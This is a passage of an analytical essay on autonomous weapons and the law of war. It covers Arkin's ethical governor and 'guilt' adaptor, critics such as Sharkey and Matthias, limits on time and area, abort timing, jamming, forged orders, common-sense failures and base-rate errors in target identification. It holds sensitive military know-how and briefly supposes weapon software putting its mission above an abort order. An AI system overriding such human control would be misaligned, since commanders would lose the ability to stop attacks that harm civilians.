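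A smaller weapon might have spared the taxi. In the prototype's example figures, the bomb has a 90 percent chance of stopping a small convoy and can hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile has a 20 percent chance but endangers civilians only within 20 feet. If four were fired and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed 59 percent of the time. A commander might reasonably choose either weapon, but the published algorithm stops at the first weapon that passes, so it never compares the bomb with the missiles. The duty of precautions includes choosing weapons that minimise civilian harm, and this search could miss a less harmful weapon that would work.

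In another scenario, loosely based on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. If the same people had gathered in an ordinary field, that rule would not have applied, and their safety would have depended on the estimate of civilian casualties.

These demonstrations show that the parts work together as designed. Given the right facts, the governor blocks a forbidden attack, reports which rule forbids it and finds a release point that meets its limits. The demonstrations do not test whether a robot can get the facts right, because each scenario begins with a correct identification. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently accurate identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations, and assume that it will become possible. The demonstrations also use invented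 weapon data and do not compare the governor with a human crew given the same targets.

### Restricting weapons after harm, and assigning responsibility before it

Arkin's team designed a companion component, the "ethical adaptor", to restrict the robot's weapons after an attack goes wrong. The robot compares the collateral damage it predicted with the damage that its sensors or people on the ground find afterwards. If the real damage is worse than predicted by more than a set margin, the adaptor raises a number that the designers call "guilt". Arkin and colleagues note that the word refers only to this number and does not imply that the robot feels anything. In simplified form, the calculation is:

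**Added guilt = mission factor × (harm score − the robot's threshold)**

The harm score combines friendly casualties, civilian casualties and any harm beyond what the target's importance allowed. As the guilt value rises, the software switches off weapons, starting with the most destructive. When it reaches its maximum, the robot cannot fire until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the restriction.

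In a simulated test, an unmanned helicopter predicted no civilian casualties and used a guided bomb, but ground forces then found that it had killed two civilians. The maximum guilt was 100 and the mission factor was 0.75. If the harm score had been 80 and the threshold zero (both invented figures), the adaptor would have added 60 to the robot's guilt. More important missions have lower factors. With a factor of 0.5, the same deaths would have added only 40, so they would have restrained the robot less.

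The adaptor also works only if someone or something detects the harm. If a drone kills the farmer but records the strike as destroying a launcher, the predicted and recorded civilian deaths are both zero, so the guilt value stays at zero.

Another component, the "responsibility advisor", works mainly before the mission. It explains each obligation to the operator in plain language, and the operator must accept them one by one by ticking a box. It can also show what ethics experts thought of similar missions in the past. Arkin and colleagues intend this to leave no doubt about who authorised the robot to kill. (The advisor also handles human overrides of the governor.)

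### Robots compared with soldiers

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and that this would save civilian lives. He does not claim that robots will behave perfectly.

Arkin's strongest reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that fails to stop at a checkpoint, because waiting could be fatal. A commander can sacrifice a robot, so it can wait until the driver's intentions are clear. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information from more sources, and to act without fear or anger. They need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. He believes this contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in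 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their abuses, and its presence might discourage abuse.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers came from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10 percent of them said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property unnecessarily or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 percent of the two groups agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

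These figures are good evidence that legal training doesn't guarantee lawful behaviour and that anger makes soldiers' behaviour worse. However, the survey measured attitudes and self-reported mistreatment, not how often soldiers mistake civilians for enemies, an error that causes most collateral damage incidents according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A robot without anger could still make that mistake. There is also no robot figure to compare with the soldiers' 10 percent.

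The survey evidence also doesn't fully match Arkin's plans. The surveyed troops were fighting a counterinsurgency, and *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* says that these robots are not a short-term goal for that kind of war. Arkin expects to use them in wars between states, in narrow situations with well-defined conditions. The robots might be most reliable in those situations, but fewer civilians may be present, so they might save fewer lives.

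### Objections from Sharkey and Matthias

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, has argued that Arkin takes for granted the hardest part of the problem, which is recognising civilians. A robot cannot follow a rule against shooting civilians unless it can identify them. The law defines a civilian, roughly, as anyone who is not a combatant, and a programmer cannot turn that definition into a sensor test. Telling civilians from combatants often requires understanding what people are doing and why.

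Sharkey also splits proportionality into an easy problem, choosing the weapon and aim point that will do the least harm to civilians, and a hard one, deciding whether the attack is worth that harm. The governor's search deals with the easy problem. For the hard one, it uses a table of answers that people chose in advance, in very rough categories. Sharkey has also objected to words such as "ethical" and "guilt", because they may lead people to trust the machine's moral judgement when it has none.

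Arkin replies that robots don't need the full moral abilities of a person if people use them only in narrow situations. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier to robots that outperform soldiers, and points out that people have built supersonic aircraft and space stations. Those successes are weak evidence that this technology will work. His better argument is that the law forbids using such a weapon until it can adequately distinguish targets and respect proportionality. On that view, Sharkey's objection is a reason not to deploy the weapon yet, and Arkin supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. He opposes an outright ban as premature because research might find a way to protect civilians better.

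The philosopher Andreas Matthias raises a different objection, which would apply even if the sensors were perfect. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he argues that the comparison with a steam engine is misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself. But an army with an armed robot also wants to win, and the governor may make that harder.

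Matthias developed this point in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. An impartial moral rule will sometimes favour the enemy, so the military has a reason to interpret it in favour of its own side. Officers write the rules of engagement in secret, and programmers turn them into secret code. Neither the public nor the enemy, whose civilians the code is supposed to protect, can check what it does. Matthias thinks independent people would have to design such software, and that it would have to be open to public inspection and democratic control.

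Matthias also says that the rules contradict each other. Arkin's book quotes rules from the Kosovo conflict that protect civilians and civilian objects but also make enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets. Matthias reads the rule about aircraft as covering airliners. The governor can resolve this contradiction because one prohibition outweighs any number of obligations. If the software recognises the aircraft as an airliner, the rule protecting civilians takes precedence. But the result depends on which rules are classified as prohibitions, and outsiders cannot see that classification.

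When the interviewers raised the survey of soldiers, Matthias replied that some customers steal from shops, but nobody suggests that only machines should do the shopping. This doesn't really answer Arkin's argument, because if machines did kill fewer civilians, the failings of soldiers would be a good reason to use them. Matthias is more persuasive when he points out that a list of abuses leaves out the soldiers who refused immoral orders, including in Nazi Germany and during the Arab Spring, and saved lives by doing so. A dictator could buy robots without a governor, or with one that contains his own rules, and they would fire on a crowd when ordered.

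Matthias had earlier argued that if a machine learns from experience, its operator may be unable to predict what it will do, and blaming the operator would be unjust. Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". Arkin and colleagues answer that the parts of their system that apply the rules do not learn in this way. People can inspect any changes the adaptor makes to the rules, and the operator receives an explanation of them before the next mission. This deals with the problem for the rules but not for target recognition, because modern recognition software usually learns from examples instead of following rules that people can read.

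### A weapon that only recognises what it must not hit

The Australian researchers Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz propose a narrower design, a weapon that would recognise clearly protected people, objects and symbols, such as a hospital with a red cross or someone who is surrendering, and avoid attacking them. They call this "minimally just", in contrast to a "maximally just" weapon that would make the full range of ethical decisions itself. A person would still choose the target and judge proportionality.

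For the patrol drone, the difference would look like this:

| Situation | Ethical governor | Minimally just weapon |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance with a visible red cross stops beside the launcher | Blocks the attack if a coded rule covers ambulances and the sensors recognise this one | Avoids the ambulance if it recognises the cross |
| People queue for a bus near the launcher | Looks for a less harmful way to attack, or blocks the attack | Offers no protection, because the queue has no protective sign |
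| The software mistakes the farmer's truck for a launcher | May approve the attack | Offers no protection unless the truck has a protective sign |

The narrower weapon protects fewer people, but it is easier to test. Engineers can photograph a red cross from many angles, in rain, dust and poor light, and count how often the software finds it. They can't test whether a military advantage justifies three deaths in the same way. The Australian field experiments that Lewis and Ilachinski mention also provide slightly more evidence for symbol recognition than exists for the governor's ability to identify combatants.

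If the software wrongly detects a red cross, the weapon loses a shot, and if it misses a real one, civilians are no worse off than they would be without the software. This makes it a sensible addition to existing weapons, including missiles that a person aims. The danger is that commanders will rely on it and check less carefully themselves, for example by not looking at recent images because they expect the weapon to stop if the target is a hospital.

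Some protected places will not be recognisable. Dust or a fallen wall may hide an emblem, a painted cross may not show up on an infrared camera, and most schools and homes have no emblem. An enemy could also paint a red cross on a rocket launcher. This is unlawful, but a weapon that always avoids the symbol would not attack the launcher. If this happened often, commanders would want to switch off the emblem recognition, and doing so would also remove its protection from real ambulances.

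### Telling military systems where aid workers are

Aid organisations can also report their locations, so that protection doesn't depend on a camera detecting a symbol. In Syria, the United Nations humanitarian office has run such a notification system since 2014. Organisations fill in a form with the position of a building or the route of a convoy and email it to the office, which forwards the information to the warring parties without checking it. The forms can contain mistakes, which gives armed forces a reason, or an excuse, to ignore them.

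Researchers have proposed a direct link between aid organisations and the AI systems that armed forces use to analyse surveillance data. An organisation would log in with secure credentials and enter the location of, say, a new field hospital. Software would compare the entry with satellite images, public photographs, intercepted calls and intelligence reports, and confirm that the military had received and checked it. The system could run continuously and would be faster than having an analyst read emails. It would also leave a record, so that after an attack on the hospital the military could not easily claim that it did not know the hospital was there.

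The proposal is for systems that inform human commanders, but a weapon could use the same data. In the ethical governor, the hospital's confirmed location would become a statement on the blackboard, so the rule against attacking hospitals would apply even if the sensors detected only an ordinary building.

A notification still has to reach the weapon in time. A drone that loses its radio link will carry the list it had at take-off, which won't include a clinic that opens an hour later. Convoys are harder to protect than buildings because they leave the reported position as soon as they move. Software that checks entries against images may also reject a real clinic if the building was a house last month and still looks like one.

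The worst misuse would be to use the list to choose targets. Some armed groups and states have attacked aid operations deliberately, and precise coordinates would help them. An enemy might also register a weapons store as a clinic or corrupt the data. Armed forces worry that the link would give hackers a way into their systems. Aid organisations have reason to worry about their neutrality if their reports feed a system that one side also uses to find targets.

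A missing entry must not count as evidence that a building is military. Many small clinics will never register, some because they have no secure connection and others because they don't trust the army that runs the system. If the software treats a missing entry as a sign that nobody protected is there, those clinics could be in more danger than before it was linked to the system.

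## Limits on time, area and targets, and calling off an attack

A coded rule against hitting hospitals works only if the weapon's data show that a building is a hospital. To follow orders such as "stop after half an hour" or "stay north of the river", the weapon needs only a clock or its own position. Limits on time and area protect civilians even when the software can't tell a farmer from a soldier, because fewer civilians come within the weapon's reach.

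*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) produced with the ICRC, notes that hours, days or even months can pass between a commander's decision and the strike. A longer delay and a larger area usually make the consequences harder to predict.

### How area and time add up

Suppose civilians enter the patrol drone's area at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. The expected number of arrivals, m, is the rate multiplied by the area and the time. To find the chance that nobody arrives, divide the operation into a huge number, n, of tiny pieces of ground and time. Each piece has a chance of m/n of containing an arrival, so the chance that they all stay empty is (1 − m/n)ⁿ. As the pieces shrink, this approaches exp(−m), where exp is the exponential function. Therefore:

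**Chance that at least one civilian enters = 1 − exp(−rate × area × time)**

With an invented rate of 0.1 civilians per square kilometre per hour, the results are:

| Area | Half an hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square kilometre | 5% | 33% |
| 10 square kilometres | 39% | 98% |

A commander can reasonably expect the small area to stay empty for half an hour, but should plan on civilians entering the large area over four hours. Cutting the large operation to two hours halves the expected number of arrivals, but lowers the chance of at least one only from 98 to 86 percent.

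Traffic on real roads varies with daily routines, which a steady arrival rate leaves out. Suppose the rate per square kilometre is 0.02 arrivals an hour in the middle of the night and 1 an hour when school ends. Over one square kilometre, the chance of an arrival is 8 percent during a four-hour operation at night and 39 percent during a half-hour operation in the afternoon. A commander who knows the school timetable may therefore reduce the risk more by rescheduling the operation than by shortening it.

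People also travel together. Four expected arrivals could come from people walking separately or from a one-in-ten chance of a bus with 40 passengers. The chance that anyone enters is 98 percent in the first case and about 10 percent in the second, but the bus would put 40 people in danger at once. Fighting nearby can also send many families down the same road within minutes.

The formula counts arrivals, so it leaves out anyone who was in the area from the start, such as a family in a farmhouse. It also doesn't predict deaths, because the drone can kill someone only if it fires near them or mistakes them for a target. It is useful for comparing plans if the arrival rate is roughly right.

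### Boundaries, expiry times and target types

A geographical boundary is a shape on the weapon's map, and the software blocks any attack outside it. The software has to check where the missile will land, because a drone inside the boundary can hit a village beyond it. Position estimates also contain errors, so designers need a margin inside the boundary. A 200-metre margin along every edge would shrink a 2-by-5-kilometre zone from 10 square kilometres to about 7.4.

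An expiry time ends the weapon's permission to attack. If a drone's missile takes 40 seconds to reach its target, the drone has to stop launching 40 seconds before the expiry time.

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for systems that complete their engagements within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If they can't, they should end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes that the original directive limited only time and that the new one adds area. He also notes that the Pentagon softened the requirement from measures that "ensure" this behaviour to measures that "provide sufficient confidence" in it. The new wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, but it leaves open how much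 confidence is sufficient.

Limits on target types reduce the number of civilian objects that could trigger a strike. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A hotel where troops are staying, or a civilian lorry that carries soldiers to the front, is a lawful target only while the military use lasts, and a stored target profile can't reflect such changes. In an example from the ICRC, civilians fleeing in utility trucks could easily trigger a weapon meant for similar trucks that soldiers have converted. The farmer with the irrigation pipe faces the same danger, because a rocket launcher may be military by nature but the truck underneath it is not distinctive.

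Commanders can also limit the number of attacks. A faulty target profile does less damage on a drone with two missiles than across a swarm with two hundred, although the limit doesn't make a mistake less likely.

Finally, armed forces can reduce how often civilians enter an area where an autonomous weapon is operating. According to SIPRI, they already use radar and radio to warn civilian ships and aircraft away from active autonomous air defences. On land, they can put up barriers and signs or broadcast warnings, though keeping people out of a populated area is much harder.

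### What happened with mines

States first tried these limits on mines. The ICRC recounts that states agreed in 1907 that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. States regulated landmines in 1980, found those rules too weak, and added stronger ones in 1996, including fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines could stay active. Most states then decided that even the stronger rules were not enough for mines set off by people, and banned those mines in 1997. SIPRI likewise concludes that fences and warning signs were ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians.

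This evidence consists of states' conclusions and doesn't measure how often fences or timers fail. It also applies only partly to drones, because a mine can remain in a field for decades after its guards leave, while a drone runs out of fuel. But a drone that crashes with a live missile leaves a similar hazard, and the history gives good reason not to rely on a boundary that somebody has to maintain.

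Designers can make a weapon stop working on its own. A self-destruction mechanism blows it up, while a self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable. Self-deactivation happens when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. The ICRC asks for a backup self-deactivation feature on autonomous weapons that a user can't monitor and switch off in time.

Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 munitions fail to self-destruct, leaving 500 active. If the backup fails in 1 percent of those, only 5 remain active, provided that the same fault doesn't disable both mechanisms. The other 495 can no longer seek targets, but they still contain explosives and could hurt a child who finds one.

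The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions combines several limits. It bans weapons that scatter smaller munitions unless, among other conditions, they carry fewer than ten of them. Each smaller munition must also detect and engage a single target object and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Some sensor-fuzed munitions, which search for a vehicle as they descend, fit this description.

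### Calling off an attack in time

The duty to suspend or cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch, even with good limits, so the ICRC argues that instructions given in advance are not enough.

Suppose the drone will fire at the launcher in 30 seconds when the school bus comes round the bend. With invented delays, an abort might go as follows:

| Step | Seconds used | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
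| The video of the bus reaches the officer | 2 | 28 |
| The officer notices the bus and understands the danger | 8 | 20 |
| The officer decides to stop the attack and sends the order | 6 | 14 |
| The order reaches the drone | 2 | 12 |
| The software checks the order and cancels the launch | 1 | 11 |

The link delay counts twice, because both the picture sent to the officer and the order sent back to the drone arrive late. If the link took ten seconds in each direction instead of two, the whole process would last 35 seconds and the missile would already be in the air. According to SIPRI, the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response ranges from milliseconds to minutes. With a delay of minutes, the officer would be too late to stop this attack but could still stop a later one.

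Some missiles accept orders in flight, so an officer can call off an attack later, when the missile is closer to impact. To do so, the officer needs somewhere to send the missile, such as an empty field that planners chose before launch, or a way to disable the warhead, though a disabled missile can still kill someone when it lands.

The drone should also report that it has stopped, because an officer who hears nothing can't tell whether the order or the reply got lost. The safe course is to send the order again. (All of this assumes that the software doesn't put its mission above the order.)

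A very fast weapon may leave no time to call off an attack. The ICRC says the attacker can't use the weapon's speed as an excuse if another feasible weapon would have let a person intervene and spare civilians. In that case, the law may require the attacker to use the slower weapon.

### What a weapon should do when it loses contact

If the link fails, nobody can send the abort order, so the drone needs instructions that it already carries.

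| Behaviour | Danger to civilians | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Nobody can call off an attack, and the commander's information gets older | Little, unless it attacks the wrong target |
| Return to base | Low if the drone can't fire on the way, though it may carry missiles over a town | The patrol ends early |
| Wait for contact | Low if it holds fire while waiting | The launcher may escape, and fuel runs down |
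| Disarm or self-destruct | No further attacks, but debris or explosives may hurt someone | The army loses the mission and perhaps the drone |

These behaviours can follow one another. For the patrol drone, the best default would probably be to hold fire at once, wait a minute or two for the signal to return, then lock its weapons and fly home along a route that avoids towns. Self-destruction makes more sense for a small munition that can't return, provided it happens over empty ground.

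Designers can also require the drone to receive a regular signal to keep its permission to fire. If the operator renews that permission every ten seconds, the drone can't fire more than ten seconds after the last valid renewal. This protects the bus even when the "hold fire" order never arrives, but even brief radio faults interrupt the mission.

Losing the link matters less while the weapon is travelling than when it is armed and searching for targets. SIPRI advises planners to expect that an enemy may jam the link, and to rely more on target limits and fail-safe mechanisms when jamming is likely.

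### Jamming, false positions and forged orders

An enemy may interfere with the limits. Jamming blocks the order to stop. A false position signal may cause the software to place the drone inside its zone when the drone is actually over a town. If the drone also gets the time from that signal, the expiry time may fail too. A forged order could cancel a lawful attack, extend the mission or move the boundary to include a village.

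An independent position check compares the satellite position with an estimate that doesn't rely on the satellite signal, such as one from motion sensors or landmarks in the camera image. These estimates also have errors, since motion sensors drift and snow can hide a landmark. If the estimates disagree by more than the margin, the software should treat the position as unknown and hold fire, rather than pick the estimate that allows the attack. A separate onboard clock can protect the expiry time in the same way.

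Authentication means checking that a message came from an authorised sender and that nobody has altered it. The check should also cover when the message was sent, or the drone might accept a genuine order that someone recorded yesterday and sent again. The US Department of Defense requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the possible consequences of unauthorised interference.

The check can be less strict for orders that stop an attack than for orders that expand it, because accepting a forged "hold fire" usually just makes a mission fail, whereas a forged "extend the area" can get people killed. It would make sense to let a single authorised operator stop the drone but require two people to widen its limits. Stop orders still need authentication, because otherwise the enemy could switch off every drone, and commanders would soon want to remove the stop function.

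Authentication can't get a message through jamming or protect against an officer who sends a foolish order with a valid code. It also fails if an enemy gets the secret codes, so the limits on area and time should hold even then. One way to ensure this is to set an outer boundary and a latest expiry time before launch and make them impossible to change by radio.

### What the limits cost

The ICRC proposes combining most of these measures. Autonomous weapons would attack only objects that are military by nature, with limits on the duration, area and number of strikes. Users would operate them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and would be able to supervise and deactivate them wherever feasible. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly.

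The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the United Nations group of government experts on these weapons, has similar limits on time, area and number of attacks. But it says only that states "should" apply them, and it refers to "military objects" without requiring them to be military by nature. Its aim is to minimise the likelihood of civilian harm, which is a weaker condition than keeping the weapons away from civilians altogether. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) asked the group to add the ICRC's stricter target rule and the ban on targeting people.

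The military objection to such limits is that they remove much of what makes these weapons useful. SIPRI lists two possible advantages of the weapons: speed and the ability to keep operating where remote control isn't viable. A drone that returns home when its link fails loses the second advantage, and an enemy who learns the boundary of the permitted area can move the launchers outside it.

The objection is serious because the exposure formula applies to launchers as well as civilians, so cutting the area and time without further information protects both. If launchers appear at random at a rate of 0.05 per square kilometre per hour, the large four-hour operation has an 86 percent chance of meeting at least one, while the small half-hour operation has a chance of about 2.5 percent.

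Good intelligence eases this conflict. A commander who knows which track the launchers use before dawn can choose a small area and a short period that contain many launchers and few civilians. Splitting a four-hour patrol into eight half-hour flights also helps, because someone can check the road after each flight and cancel the next one. This takes more fuel and more of the crew's time, and a launcher may get past between flights.

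Of these limits, the ICRC's condition that civilians be absent would restrict armed forces the most. It would rule out the patrol drone's mission on an open road and most autonomous attacks in towns, where enemy forces may be hiding. The army could still use a remotely piloted drone there, but it would lose the ability to attack when jamming is heavy or human operators are too slow. The same set of limits would place almost no restriction on a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea.

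## What systems without common sense get wrong

Even on a short patrol over a small area, someone will eventually walk into the drone's view, and the software has to interpret what that person is doing. Recognising an object means giving it the right name, such as "rifle" or "truck", but understanding a situation also takes common sense. Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and their purposes that lets someone interpret a situation they were not prepared for. The coded rules that forbid attacks on civilians work only if the software interprets the situation correctly.

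### Four people on the road

Suppose the patrol drone is also allowed to attack enemy fighters, and its target profile for a fighter is a person with a rifle. In one afternoon it detects a soldier who wants to surrender, a wounded fighter, a farmer and a child.

The law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided that he doesn't attack anyone or try to escape. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons in the Texas National Security Review, points out that the soldier has to make his surrender clear, for example by laying down his rifle and raising his hands or by waving a white flag, so nobody has to guess what he is thinking. The article adds that machines can reliably recognise such gestures and that some existing platforms already do. This is a good answer for a soldier who makes the standard gesture in plain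 view, but one with a broken arm may raise only one hand, and one without a flag may hold up a pale shirt. A person understands these gestures without having seen them before, because he knows what the soldier is trying to achieve.

Wounded fighters are hard for a robot to judge. Human Rights Watch's *Case Against Killer Robots* (2012) describes a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. The intruder may be seriously wounded, slightly wounded, faking an injury, or unhurt but knocked over by the blast. If the robot can't tell which, it may shoot again at someone who is no longer a threat. Under the law, a wounded fighter is protected once he can no longer defend himself, but even a badly wounded one is a lawful target if he keeps firing.

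*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman in a trench can hear screams and look at the enemy before he fires, but the pilot of a fast jet can't, and the law does not demand the same of both. Using a drone with poor sensors is therefore not always unlawful. This seems right about the pilot, but a commander chooses the drone's sensors before the mission. If a drone with a better camera was available, the duty of precautions may have required the commander to send that one.

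A farmer may carry a rifle to keep jackals off his goats. In many civil wars, civilians and fighters carry the same weapons and wear the same clothes, and the law requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat them as one. The article's solution is to hold fire until someone uses a weapon in a hostile way, for example by aiming it at friendly troops. The software would then need to determine whether the person is armed and where the weapon points. This rule would protect the farmer as long as the rifle stays on his shoulder. It would miss lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by phone, but a cautious program would treat them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence.

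In an example from Human Rights Watch, two children play with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. Software might detect two armed people and a third running towards the soldier. A rule that treats aiming a gun as a sign of hostility would make an attack more likely, because children do aim toy guns at soldiers. A human soldier could recognise the game and the mother's fear, though not always. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, acknowledges that people also struggle to see through smoke, or to judge a figure in the shadows while under fire.

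### Sharkey's argument about distinction

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) argues that robots can't comply with the principle of distinction because they lack adequate sensing, a usable definition of a civilian, and common sense.

Sharkey says that cameras, infrared sensors and lasers may show that something is human but can't show much else. Laboratory systems could recognise still faces, but British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. This part of his argument has aged the most. He thought that robots might gain some limited ability to tell people apart, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Thirteen years later, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* claimed that machines could already match clothing to an enemy uniform, though this helps only in wars where fighters wear uniforms.

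Sharkey repeats his argument against the ethical governor, that nobody can turn the legal meaning of "civilian" into code. He adds that the 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the definition to common sense. Machine learning software can learn from labelled pictures without a written definition, but someone still has to label them. A photograph of a man with a rifle doesn't show whether he is a farmer or a fighter, so the software may learn from guesses.

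The argument is strongest on common sense. Sharkey gives the example of the Harpy, a weapon that hunts radars. It checks a database to see whether a radar is friendly, but it can't tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school, so it could classify the signal correctly and still kill schoolchildren.

Sharkey suspects that human-level discrimination may be computationally intractable, meaning that no realistic amount of computing could achieve it. He doesn't prove this, and he concedes in a footnote that an unexpected breakthrough could change his mind. His claim about the weapons of 2012 is much better supported, and it was enough to make his practical point that nobody could rely on those weapons to protect civilians.

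He also borrows a warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested naming it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone else was still convinced. If the designers of the ethical governor renamed its statement "target identified" as G0034, readers would see only that a score was above a threshold.

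### The frame problem

Common sense also lets a person ignore almost all of an action's consequences. An officer deciding whether to fire at a launcher will think about the bus due in five minutes, but not about whether the missile will change the price of bread. Programmers have found it very hard to write down what makes a consequence relevant, a difficulty that AI researchers call the frame problem.

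In 1984, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a story about three robots to explain what goes wrong without common sense. The first robot has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that works out every consequence of its actions. The bomb explodes while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it runs out of time while listing the thousands it has decided to ignore.

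In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs shows that the problem arises even with a single moral rule. He imagines a robot in a room with towers of soda cans. The robot must never knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator, and the red tower belongs to someone else. The robot refuses the order "knock down the red tower". But if the operator steers it in front of the tower and orders it to go straight, it drives through the cans, because nobody gave it a rule about what happens when it drives into something.

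A programmer can add that rule, but the red tower may also be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower may fall onto it. If the robot can throw things or repaint the towers, the programmer needs still more rules. Just 20 facts that may each be true or false have 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Briggs notes that nobody wants a robotic weapon to work through millions of possible misuses during an enemy attack.

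Human Rights Watch applies the problem to proportionality. In its example, an autonomous aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city, where cars come and go and a school bus may arrive at any moment. The software has to account for every movement and keep revising its estimate of the harm.

Modern neural networks avoid the paralysis of Dennett's robots because they learn from examples which features of a scene usually matter, instead of listing consequences one by one. But a network can learn to rely on a feature that happened to be useful in its training pictures, and then give a confident answer even when that feature is missing or misleading.

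### Reading other minds

Briggs's robot needs to judge whether people are telling the truth. When its operator says that its sensor is broken and the red tower is really green, the robot knocks the tower down. An improved version trusts its sensors over the operator, but believes him when he claims that the owner has given him the tower. The next version stops believing anything the operator says once he has given a forbidden order, so it is useless to people who forgot which tower was which. Briggs concludes that the robot has to work out what the operator knows and intends.

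Human Rights Watch quotes a similar argument about war by the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello. Where civilians are present, a weapon has to identify the combatants, which often requires attributing intentions to people. People understand intentions partly through emotions, as with the frightened mother. A system without emotions can't use its own feelings to predict what others will feel or do.

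The conclusion rules out only one method of prediction, imagining oneself in the other person's place. Software might still learn from experience how frightened parents move, just as vets predict the behaviour of animals whose inner lives they don't share. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law is concerned with conduct and never requires a soldier to discover secret intentions. That is convincing for surrender, where the law requires a clear sign. It is less convincing for a child with a toy gun, because aiming a toy and aiming a rifle can look the same from the air, and the difference lies in the child's purpose.

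### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that software watches a town of 1,000 people, 10 of whom are combatants, and classifies both combatants and civilians correctly 95 percent of the time. It flags 9.5 of the 10 combatants on average. It also flags 5 percent of the 990 civilians, which is 49.5 people. Of the 59 people flagged, only about 16 percent are combatants:

**Share of flags that are correct = flagged combatants ÷ (flagged combatants + flagged civilians) = 9.5 ÷ 59 ≈ 16%**

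So five out of six flagged people are civilians, even though the software is right about 95 percent of each group. The reason is that there are so many more civilians to be wrong about. The share depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of combatants among the people the software observes:

| Combatants per 1,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
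|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 49.95 | 2% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

An overall accuracy figure can therefore mislead a buyer. Software that never flagged anyone would be right about 990 of the 1,000 people in this town, or 99 percent, but it would be useless to an army. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, the software that flags one civilian in 20 would have to flag no more than about one in 940.

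The same arithmetic applies to a certainty threshold like the one in the ethical governor. Suppose engineers trained and tested the software on pictures in which half the people were combatants, and it reports 95 percent certainty that someone is a combatant. The evidence is then 19 times as likely to come from a combatant as from a civilian. But civilians in the town outnumber combatants 99 to 1, so the odds that the person is a combatant are 19 to 99, which is again a 16 percent chance. Engineers can correct for this if they know the base rate, but in a war it varies from street to street, and an army may have little idea what it is.

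A second check can help a great deal. If a second classifier were equally good and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 9 combatants and 2.5 civilians would be flagged by both, so 78 percent of the people flagged by both would be combatants. But errors are seldom independent. If the farmer's rifle fooled the first classifier, it will probably fool another that uses the same camera.

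Holding fire until someone aims a weapon also raises the base rate, because someone who aims a rifle at soldiers is far more likely to be a combatant than someone who lives in a town. This could move the software from one of the upper rows of the table to the bottom one. The remaining errors would be cases like the toy gun.

A soldier who is right 95 percent of the time about both groups would also wrongly suspect 49.5 civilians. He may ask for more evidence because he knows most people in the town are civilians, but psychologists have found that people often neglect such base rates.

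### Accepting mistakes in advance

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that an army may, and in some cases must, use a weapon it expects to misidentify some civilians. In the article's example, an enemy command centre in a city contains five to ten civilians. The attacker can destroy it with a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone. The drone recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. It would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians.

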